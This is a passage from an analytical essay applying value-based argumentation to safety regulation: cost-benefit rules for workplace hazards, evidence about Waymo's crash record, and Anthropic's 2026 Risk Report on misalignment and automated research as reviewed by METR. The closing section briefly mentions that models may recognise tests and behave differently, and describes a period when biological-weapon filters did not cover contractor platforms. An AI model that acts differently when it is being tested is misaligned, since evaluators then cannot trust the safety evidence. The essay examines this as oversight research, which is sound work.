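- *Expense* (low cost): the company should not install it, because of what it costs.

*Expense* attacks *Install*. If life ranks above low cost, the attack fails and the company must install the safeguard, even if it costs £1 billion. If life does not rank above low cost, the attack succeeds and the company may refuse to spend even £1. With a factor of 10, the British rule requires the safeguard at £50,000 but not at £1 million. No single ranking gives both answers, because the two cases differ only in the safeguard's price, which the model does not record.

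Splitting low cost into two values, with "avoiding a huge cost" ranked above life and "avoiding a small cost" below it, would not let the ranking decide the case. A cost of £50,000 is small compared with an explosion that could kill 20 people but huge compared with five bruised knees. The modeller would have to compare cost with risk before choosing the label, and that comparison would already settle the outcome. The same happens if the modeller adds "the cost is grossly disproportionate" as a factual argument. Every audience would have to accept it, along with the factor of 10 and the £1.25 million, which are not facts about the plant.

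Numerical weights, like those in Bodanza and Freidin's quantitative framework, come closer. For example, each pound of benefit could count ten times as much as each pound of cost. But HSE allows a greater disproportion where the risk is higher, so the weight would have to change from case to case.

The British rule does contain something like a ranking at the top of the scale. The 2004 draft does not let a company use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, so above the upper limit an argument from low cost fails however expensive the precaution. Between the limits, the company has to weigh cost against safety. In this middle range, the American rule for toxic materials ranks health above cost once a risk is significant and a precaution feasible, whatever the ratio of cost to benefit. If a £1 million precaution against a toxic fume produced health benefits worth only £8,200,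 an employer in a prosperous industry could refuse it under the British test but probably not under the cotton dust ruling.

### What else a ranking leaves out

In *Audiences and Argument Strength*, Bench-Capon has since called it an oversimplification to describe an audience by its values alone. Two people may also disagree because they trust different authorities or differ in their aversion to risk or loss. A risk-averse person may prefer a certain gain in a lesser value to an uncertain gain in a greater one, while a loss-averse person may prefer protecting a lesser value from harm to promoting a greater one. How strongly an action promotes a value can matter too. Bench-Capon does not think these considerations have a fixed order. The same person may take a risk on a day when they feel lucky and refuse it the next.

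HSE's disproportion factors look like a legal form of risk aversion. The £8,200 already reflects how likely the explosion is and how many people it would kill, and the factor of 10 adds further caution because the accident would be so bad. An audience could accept both HSE's ranking of life over money and its £1.25 million figure and still think a factor of 3 was enough.

Bench-Capon's example of a conflict between authority and values is *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), a death penalty case in which all nine justices of the US Supreme Court wrote their own opinions. Justice Marshall held that precedent should give way when society's values change, while Chief Justice Burger wanted to follow an earlier decision regardless of the values. To predict their votes, one would need to know how much weight each of them gave to precedent, as well as how they ranked life, punishment and public order, and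 that weight is itself disputed.

### Arguing about the ranking

Bench-Capon's original model does not provide for such an argument, because each audience's ranking is complete from the start. Sanjay Modgil, a computer scientist at King's College London, extended Dung's theory so that an argument can attack an attack. In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon define an extended framework as ⟨*Args*, *R*, *D*⟩. *Args* and *R* are Dung's arguments and attacks, and *D* lists which arguments attack which attacks. Given a set *S* of accepted arguments, *x* defeats *y* if *x* attacks *y* and no member of *S* attacks that attack. If two arguments express opposite preferences, they must also attack each other.

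In their example, the BBC forecasts sun and CNN forecasts rain, so the two forecasts attack each other. One speaker says the BBC is more trustworthy, which attacks CNN's attack on the BBC. The other replies that, according to statistics, CNN is more accurate, which attacks the BBC's attack on CNN. These two preferences attack each other. The second speaker adds that statistics are a better guide than instinct, which attacks the trustworthiness argument's attack on the statistical argument and settles the matter in favour of rain.

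The cotton dust case has the same structure. With *Limit 100* out of reach, *Limit 200* and *Limit 500* attack each other, and three further arguments concern the ranking:

- *Health first*: workers' health matters more than low cost. It attacks *Limit 500*'s attack on *Limit 200*.
- *Cost first*: low cost matters more than workers' health. It attacks *Limit 200*'s attack on *Limit 500*.
- *Act*: Congress placed workers' health above cost, as far as feasible. It attacks *Cost first*'s attack on *Health first*.

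Without *Act*, *Health first* and *Cost first* defeat each other, and there are two preferred extensions, one for each limit. Adding *Act* stops *Cost first* from defeating *Health first*. *Health first* still defeats *Cost first* and protects *Limit 200*, so the only preferred extension is {*Act*, *Health first*, *Limit 200*}.

Rehnquist's dissent also fits into the graph. His claim that Congress avoided the choice attacks *Act*, and if it stands, the deadlock returns and the Secretary has to choose. Brennan's reading of the word "feasible" attacks Rehnquist's claim. In the original model, somebody would have to delete the cost-first ranking from *P* without recording a reason. In this graph, the reason is an argument that anyone can inspect and dispute. They could ask, for example, whether a legislature deserves this priority.

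An extended framework can also record the result of weighing. At £50,000, the argument "this cost is not grossly disproportionate" attacks *Expense*'s attack on *Install*, so the audience accepts *Install*. At £1 million, that argument is false, so the audience rejects *Install*. Because the argument blocks only this attack, not every attack based on low cost, it doesn't commit the audience to paying whatever safety costs. The arithmetic happens outside the framework, but a critic can attack the argument by disputing the factor of 10 or the value put on a life.

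Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that frameworks arranged in levels like this one can be rewritten as ordinary Dung graphs. For each attack of *x* on *y*, they add an argument that *x* is not acceptable and another that *x* defeats *y*. The argument *x* attacks the claim that it is not acceptable, which attacks the claim that *x* defeats *y*, which attacks *y*. A preference can then attack the claim of defeat like any other argument. The rewriting does not make checking every audience any easier, since each complete ranking needs its own argument.

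It does help in debate. Searle held that people more often work out their preferences while deciding than start with them, and Modgil and Bench-Capon describe a game in which rankings emerge in this way. Suppose a speaker defends a claim that holds under every ranking, as Hal's justification did in the first graph of the insulin dispute. In earlier games, the speaker had to declare a ranking to answer an objection. In this one, the speaker can put life first and, if the opponent insists on putting property first, withdraw the original preference and win on the opponent's ranking.

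### Challenges to both rules

The American ruling still stands, and recent attempts to revive Rehnquist's objection have failed. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Allstates Refractory Contractors v. Su*, a challenge to the power Congress gave OSHA to set workplace safety standards, although two justices wanted to take the case. In 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court rejected a similar challenge to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services.

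The British test is less secure. In a 2011 case about hearing damage in knitting factories, a UK Supreme Court judge called gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only what is reasonably practicable, according to *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* by the law firm Burges Salmon. HSE kept the test in its guidance. Fingleton (2025) then reported to the Prime Minister, in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, on how to build nuclear power stations faster. Burges Salmon sees one of his recommendations as an attempt to give effect to the judge's remark. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the review also concluded that the government, not individual regulators, must define how much risk the country will tolerate.

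The government accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in March 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026). Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to appoint a panel to examine how the nuclear industry applies HSE's risk limits, with a report due by June 2026. The government expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary laws. If the definition contains a fixed factor, employers and inspectors can calculate the most a company must spend, but they can still argue about the probability of an accident and the value of preventing a death. A definition in words would leave the size of the factor to HSE and the courts.

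## Driverless taxis in San Francisco: how much evidence is enough, and for whom

California officials judging driverless taxis had no ruling like the cotton dust decision to establish how safety ranked against other goods. In 2023 they also had very little evidence about how safe the cars were. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry paying passengers in it. San Francisco can object but cannot overrule either agency.

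### The 2023 vote and what followed

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, and General Motors owned most of Cruise. Both companies argued that driverless cars would save lives because human drivers drink, text and fall asleep. Some blind residents supported them because the cars would let them travel alone. Other residents had immobilised some of the cars in July by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

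The city objected mainly that driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews. Its fire department had recorded 55 such incidents that year, for instance when a car stopped in front of a fire engine. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma voted against the companies because she thought the CPUC knew too little about this problem. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former lawyer for Cruise, acknowledged that there were not yet data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he voted in favour because of their potential to make the roads safer.

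Much of this dispute concerned a single value, preventing deaths. The companies expected driverless taxis to reduce deaths in crashes, and the fire department feared they would cause deaths by delaying rescues. Ranking values could not settle that disagreement, so the commissioners needed more evidence.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It called the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting their safety, because officials said they had not seen the part of the video that showed the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise later reported that its staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the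 dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

Waymo's cars drove 70,000 miles without a human driver in San Francisco in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024, according to *Rise of the machines*, a study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities.

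Waymo has had the most trouble on freeways. In May 2026, its cars drove into active construction zones. The company recalled its software, and Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that it was ready to return to the freeways at the end of July. In November, three of its cars entered a closed stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get past police officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the order stands until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) reports Waymo's reply that the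 incidents on Highway 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

### Waymo's safety case and its crash record

Waymo treats being safer than human drivers and being safe enough as separate claims. It publishes crash statistics to support the first. It argues the second in a safety case before it releases a new version of the system, and the top claim of that case is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk.

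To support its safety claim, Waymo lists hazards in the car's hardware, its driving behaviour and the running of the fleet, and sets acceptance criteria for them. A separate review, the Case Credibility Assessment, examines whether the criteria are justified and the evidence is trustworthy. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo treats its figures as predictions until the cars are on the road, and then keeps checking them.

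*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one of the criteria, in which Waymo compares the car's response to a developing collision with that of a modelled driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. The car must do about as well or better in each group of scenarios and for each group of road users, so good results in one group cannot make up for bad results in another. This standard is much higher than average human driving, which includes driving drunk or while looking at a phone.

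It may still be unclear who decides what risk is unreasonable. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a proposal for structuring safety arguments about automated vehicles, bases its main claim on "stakeholder-dependent risk acceptance criteria", so the answer may vary with the audience.

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It leaves out freeways, where the company has too few miles for a comparison. The counts below follow from the published figures, and the intervals from the counts if we treat the human rates as exact:

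| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85) |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% (85–97) |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% (74–94) |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% (64–92) |

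These intervals account only for chance. Waymo also had to estimate how many injury crashes human drivers never report to the police, and it used a national figure of 32%. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. In September 2026, Waymo announced on its blog that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. That claim is too confident because it treats the difference between 1,024 and 183 as a minimum, even though the 1,024 is an estimate.

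Teoh and colleagues read the reports on crashes between 2021 and 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. Their study is a useful check because it used this method instead of adjusting for unreported crashes. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

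The result for San Francisco was weaker, at 35% fewer crashes. That figure rests on 25 crashes, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. The choice of human crash rate for comparison also matters a lot. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes in the San Francisco area at 1.27 per million miles. Waymo puts it at 6.71, partly because it adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars mostly drive. Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on either figure, 76% fewer in the IIHS study and 90% fewer in Waymo's own.

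### Who bears the risk and who answers for it

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that even a correct comparison of averages would not show that the cars are acceptably safe. One objection he and the law professor William Widen raise in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* is that driverless cars could reduce total deaths while putting some people at greater risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 people in cars and 40 pedestrians a year, and a driverless fleet would kill 10 people in cars and 50 pedestrians. Deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but pedestrians, who get nothing from the rides, would be in more danger.

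Waymo's figures partly address this, since injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have all fallen sharply. But the benefit varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The comparison also has no category for road workers on freeways, or for patients whose ambulances are stuck behind a stationary taxi.

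Koopman and Widen's other objection concerns responsibility. A surgeon who carelessly kills a patient is liable even after saving a hundred others. Similarly, if a driverless car runs a red light and kills someone, the fleet's good average is no answer to the victim's family. Koopman and Widen want the law to hold the computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver, with the manufacturer answerable for any breach. Police in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, ran into a gap in responsibility in September 2025, when they stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, California's police have been able to give the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to the DMV.

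In the model's terms, Koopman and Widen add arguments that promote fairness and accountability. *Fewer injuries* promotes life, so it does not defeat these arguments for audiences that rank fairness or accountability above life. A better crash record would strengthen the factual case for *Fewer injuries*, but it could not make an audience rank life first.

### Which disputes the data settled

It is no longer reasonable to doubt that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on ordinary city streets, although in 2023 a reasonable person could still doubt this about driverless cars. If Waymo's cars caused serious injuries as often as human drivers do, we would expect 58 serious-injury crashes, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be less than one in a billion billion. No plausible error in the human rate could explain a difference that large.

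The risk to cyclists is a smaller example. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had crashed with cyclists at 1.19 times the human rate, but this estimate came from three crashes, and its interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. Somebody worried about cyclists could have cited the 1.19, while others could have cited the 0.38. In Waymo's larger data set, which counts only crashes with injuries, the rate is now 74% or more below the human rate.

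Other disputes have continued as the data improved. Streetsblog SF (2026), which campaigns for safer streets, accepted the IIHS findings but called the human standard far too low. Teoh and colleagues similarly note that crashing less often than humans doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe", because the human rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. A regulator can compare a driverless car with the average driver, to see what happens if it replaces one, or with a careful driver, to see how far it falls short of what we might demand. Both comparisons are factual, but a regulator can't use data to decide between them.

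The argument about emergencies has also lasted. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists alongside the good crash figures. In July 2026, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, raised the issue with the state after Waymo's cars worsened traffic on Independence Day, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). Part of this dispute persists only because the crash comparison doesn't measure these disruptions. Good records of how long the cars delay fire engines, and of what happens to the people waiting, might settle much of it.

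Better records would have helped Ben Fisher less. His two-year-old daughter fell on a crossing in San Francisco in August 2026, and a Waymo stopped within 13 feet of her. Fisher says it nearly ran her over, and the company says it would not have hit her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*). Both statements could be true, because a car that is certain to stop in time can still come closer to a child than a parent finds acceptable.

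### How the cost of an error sets the standard of proof

In 2023, Commissioners Reynolds and Shiroma had the same thin evidence, but Reynolds thought it was enough to go ahead and Shiroma didn't. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner explained how this can happen without either person misreading the evidence. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we should want far more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

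Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. A little algebra shows how values enter. Let *p* be the probability that driverless cars are deadlier than human drivers. Let *A* be the cost of approving them if they are deadlier, and *W* the cost of making everyone wait if they are not. Approving has an expected cost of *pA*, and waiting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. Approving is better when

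*p* < *W* / (*A* + *W*)

Someone who thinks that wrongly approving the cars is four times as bad as wrongly delaying them should approve once *p* falls below one in five. Someone who thinks it is 19 times as bad should wait until *p* is below one in 20. If they agree that the evidence puts *p* at one in ten, they will still disagree about whether to treat the cars as safe.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis, here one in ten, instead of accepting the hypothesis, and leave the decision to whoever has to make it. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability accepts a claim about that probability, and so must have decided that the evidence for the claim was good enough.

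Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's side in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by showing that scientists face such decisions before they have any probability to report. Pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue, from rats exposed to the chemical dioxin, reported different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who counts them as tumours risks exaggerating the danger, which could lead to needless regulation. One who leaves them out risks hiding a danger to public health.

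The same thing happened in the IIHS study. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in its main comparison, Teoh and colleagues were confident that a reasonable person would have called the police about only 25. They marked the other 39 as "maybe" and counted them all, to be conservative. Leaving them out would have put Waymo's crash rate 88% below the human rate instead of 68%. They had to choose which error to risk before they could compare the rates, and their choice was sensible because overstating the safety of cars that millions of people share the road with seems worse than understating it.

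### How many miles without a death

Deaths are where the standard of proof makes the most difference, because they are rare. Suppose that a fleet has fatal crashes at a rate of *r* per mile and that they happen independently. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To show with confidence *C* that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, we set *r* to the human rate and ask for a distance so long that a fleet that deadly would probably not have got through it:

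e^(−*rn*) = 1 − *C*, so *n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the fleet has to drive about three times the distance that human drivers cover between fatal crashes.

In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles on ordinary roads in the cities where Waymo operated. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, or one every 45 million miles, so the fleet would need about 136 million miles. The national death rate was lower, at about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, partly because it includes freeways, and it gives 238 million miles. (The best-known version of the calculation, *Driving to Safety* by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, used an earlier rate of 1.09 and got 275 million.)

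| Confidence demanded | Miles without a fatal crash (local rate) | Miles without a death (national rate) | Chance that a fleet half as deadly would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73 million | 128 million | 45% |
| 90% | 104 million | 183 million | 32% |
| 95% | 136 million | 238 million | 22% |
| 99% | 209 million | 365 million | 10% |
| 99.9% | 313 million | 548 million | 3% |

The last column shows the downside of caution. A fleet that killed half as many people per mile as human drivers would fail the 95% test more than three times out of four, because it would probably have at least one fatal crash before completing the required distance. Raising the standard from 80% to 99% nearly triples that distance and makes the public much more likely to go without a fleet that would have saved lives.

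In August 2023, the companies had driven far less than any of these distances. Even after ten million miles, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have no fatal crashes four times out of five. By the end of 2024, Waymo had driven about 50 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would do the same about one time in three.

Waymo's record of no fatal crashes ended the next month, when a speeding car hit a row of vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another vehicle. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit him. Each fatal crash raises the distance required. At 95% confidence and the local rate, it is about 215 million miles with one fatal crash and 286 million with two. Waymo had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, a little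 short of the distance required with two, and it agrees that it has driven too little to draw a conclusion about deaths.

If we left out both crashes because a car hit from behind has done nothing wrong, we would also have to remove blameless drivers from the human rate, which the police data make difficult. Waymo has also changed its software many times over those 271 million miles. A strict reader might count only the current version's miles, but then no version would drive far enough to provide the evidence before the next one replaced it.

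### What this does to the rule about facts

Bench-Capon's rule that every audience ranks fact highest works well for Carla's ten vials of insulin. It is harder to apply to these three arguments about Waymo at the end of 2024:

- *Record*: Waymo has driven 50 million miles without a fatal crash, which a fleet as deadly as human drivers would manage about one time in three.
- *No deadlier*: Waymo's cars are no deadlier than human drivers.
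- *Too early*: 50 million miles is too short a record to rely on when a mistake would cost lives.

*Too early* attacks *No deadlier*. *Record* is plainly a fact, and *No deadlier* looks like one because it is a claim about the world that is either true or false. If we label *No deadlier* a fact and *Too early* an argument from life, the attack fails for every audience, and the company has protected a poorly supported claim from the objection that its support is poor. If we label both as facts, the attack succeeds for every audience, including people who would reasonably accept less evidence. Either way, whoever assigns the labels imposes one standard of proof on everyone.

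A defender of the model can reply that only *Record* should count as a fact, so every audience has to accept the miles and the one-in-three chance. Two arguments about what to do then replace *No deadlier* in the graph. Under *Expand*, the state should let the fleet grow now because people need the transport. Under *Hold*, it should limit the fleet until the record is longer because an error would kill people. As with the two railway plans, the choice depends on how an audience ranks access and life. This is Jeffrey's answer to Rudner in the form of a graph, and I think it is the right way to draw most disputes of this kind.

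A value-based framework works less well when both sides appeal to life. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If *Expand* rests on the lives that would be lost through delay, it has the same value as *Hold*, and the two defeat each other under every ranking. The two sides differ over the ratio of *A* to *W*. A ranking cannot express this, just as it cannot express the British rule on gross disproportion, though an extended framework could record the result of weighing the two errors.

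The defender can better answer the worry that inductive risk lets wishful thinking back in by using Douglas's distinction between two roles for values. Values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but they may not serve as evidence. A resident who hates the cars can demand 99% confidence because she thinks a mistake would be terrible, but she can't deny that the cars have driven 50 million miles. She also can't ask for 136 million miles and then ask for 209 million once the cars have driven them, unless she explains why a mistake has become more serious. The same applies to a company that calls 50 million miles ample when there has been no fatal crash and too few to mean anything after one. It therefore helps if each side states its standard before the results come in.

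The DMV's freeway order also makes more sense in these terms. The agency acted after a handful of incidents in which nobody was hurt. Those would be weak evidence that Waymo's freeway driving was deadlier than a human's, but the DMV claimed only that the cars were a hazard to road workers, and they had kept driving into construction zones after a recall meant to stop it. A needless restriction would only have slowed passengers' trips, whereas waiting for a collision might have led to a worker's death. Waymo could not rebut the claim with its 271 million miles of driving, because all of them were on city streets.

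Even *Record* may not be free of values, because, as Douglas points out, counting itself involves judgement. The defender can fall back from the crash rate to the number of crashes, and then to what each report said about the damage, until nobody disputes the evidence. How far they need to go depends on how close the evidence is to somebody's standard. Waymo's crash rate is well below the human rate with or without the 39 doubtful crashes, so including them changes nobody's verdict. For deaths, the fleet could pass or fail depending on whether one counts crashes in which someone else ran into one of its parked or stationary cars.

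## Releasing a frontier AI model: one argument, three audiences

Anyone who distrusts Waymo's crash rate can examine the reports of individual crashes, as Teoh and colleagues did, but people who distrust the developer of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable in existence) have much less evidence to examine. The catastrophes they fear have not happened, so nobody can count them, and the developer holds most of the evidence about how likely they are.

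Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the latest developer's assessment to receive a published judgement from an outside reviewer. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published the report on 14 August, and it covers the period to 15 July. It deals with three dangers: misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend), the automation of research and development, and help with making chemical or biological weapons. The report covers more than the case for releasing one product, because a model can also do damage while only the company's own staff are using it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the report also covers Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release.

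### What Anthropic concluded and what METR doubted

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It had rated the risk "very low" in February, and it thought the evidence could still plausibly support that rating.

Anthropic builds this part of its argument from eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all its behaviour without anyone having noticed. Another is that, if a model did, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. That is modest protection, so the low rating depends heavily on the misalignment being absent in the first place. Anthropic lists ways in which it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also claims to have considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong, which is the sort of completeness claim that Rushby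 asks for. (Another part of the report is a review of the assessment by Claude.)

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. In a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

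To review the section on automated research, METR saw a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic and METR also differed over how to describe how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public report, Anthropic said the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators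 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both descriptions are true of 1.97. But "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests that the company is safely short of a line, while a reader who sees "roughly two" may ask what happens when the company reaches it. Readers of the public version had only Anthropic's description.

METR had criticized the previous report more sharply. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and because earlier METR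 research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The argument also left out the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all the research itself.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but other evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of these fields.

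METR therefore accepted the February report's conclusion but not its argument. Under Kelly's rule that a certifier should accept a case with no major flaws, the report would have failed even though its conclusion was probably right. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR could not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model, because the absence of public reports is evidence only after the public has used the model.

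| What METR questioned | Report | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a missing survey answer as a negative one | February | Fact |
| Whether the survey supports "very low" | February | Sufficiency of evidence |
| Leaving out acceleration before full automation | February | Missing argument |
| "Not yet by a factor of 2" or "roughly two" | August | Description of an estimate |
| Whether the models had crossed the early warning threshold | August | Fact, on uncertain evidence |

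None of these differences is plainly about values. The threshold comes closest, because someone has to decide whether to warn when a crossing is plausible or only when it is probable. That decision is a matter of inductive risk, and waiting until everyone is sure would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

METR and Anthropic could mostly avoid values because they were discussing how large the risk was. But whether a low risk of catastrophe is acceptable may depend on what someone expects to gain from the technology. Mowshowitz writes that what people think of Anthropic depends on which parts they care about most and on what they think would be sufficient, so both values and the standard of evidence matter.

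### What outsiders cannot check

On the same day as its November review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. Much of that material had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it even with full access.

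Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Because some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, the general policy in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is to show it to outside evaluators, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

The August report gives an example of what outsiders can miss. In May 2025 Anthropic began using filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms through which outside contractors and others gave feedback on the models. Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

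Anthropic searched the transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Its own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the models. The search suggests the gap did little harm. But for eleven months, anyone outside the company who assumed the filters covered all users was mistaken and had no way to find out. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, about four months after it closed the gap.

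### A release decision as a graph

A small value-based framework can show how much depends on how people judge this secrecy. The audiences are imaginary, and their rankings are assigned for the calculation. They are not the stated views of Anthropic, METR, a regulator or anyone else.

Suppose that a developer wants to release a new frontier model, and that the dispute comes down to four arguments:

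- *Release* (benefit): the developer should release the model, because it will help people with their work and research.
- *Withhold* (safety): the developer should not release it, because it could contribute to a catastrophe.
- *Safeguards* (safety): the danger is no reason to withhold the model, because the safeguards are sufficient.
- *Unchecked* (accountability): the people exposed to the risk need not accept *Safeguards*, because they cannot check the evidence for it.

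*Withhold* attacks *Release*, *Safeguards* attacks *Withhold*, and *Unchecked* attacks *Safeguards*. Every audience accepts *Unchecked* because nothing attacks it. Its attack on *Safeguards* fails for audiences that rank safety above accountability, so they accept *Safeguards* too. They must then reject *Withhold*, however they rank the other values, because it shares a value with *Safeguards*. Other audiences reject *Safeguards* and accept *Withhold*, but its attack on *Release* fails for those that rank benefit above safety.

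| Ranking, highest first | Arguments accepted | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, safety, accountability | *Unchecked*, *Safeguards*, *Release* | Yes |
| Benefit, accountability, safety | *Unchecked*, *Withhold*, *Release* | Yes |
| Safety, benefit, accountability | *Unchecked*, *Safeguards*, *Release* | Yes |
| Safety, accountability, benefit | *Unchecked*, *Safeguards*, *Release* | Yes |
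| Accountability, benefit, safety | *Unchecked*, *Withhold*, *Release* | Yes |
| Accountability, safety, benefit | *Unchecked*, *Withhold* | No |

Five of the six rankings accept *Release*, but for different reasons, so the count could mislead a developer who takes it as broad support. Two of the five audiences reject *Safeguards* and would release the model anyway, because they rank its benefits above the danger. For them *Withhold* is an outranked objection, like the collision risk on the railway.

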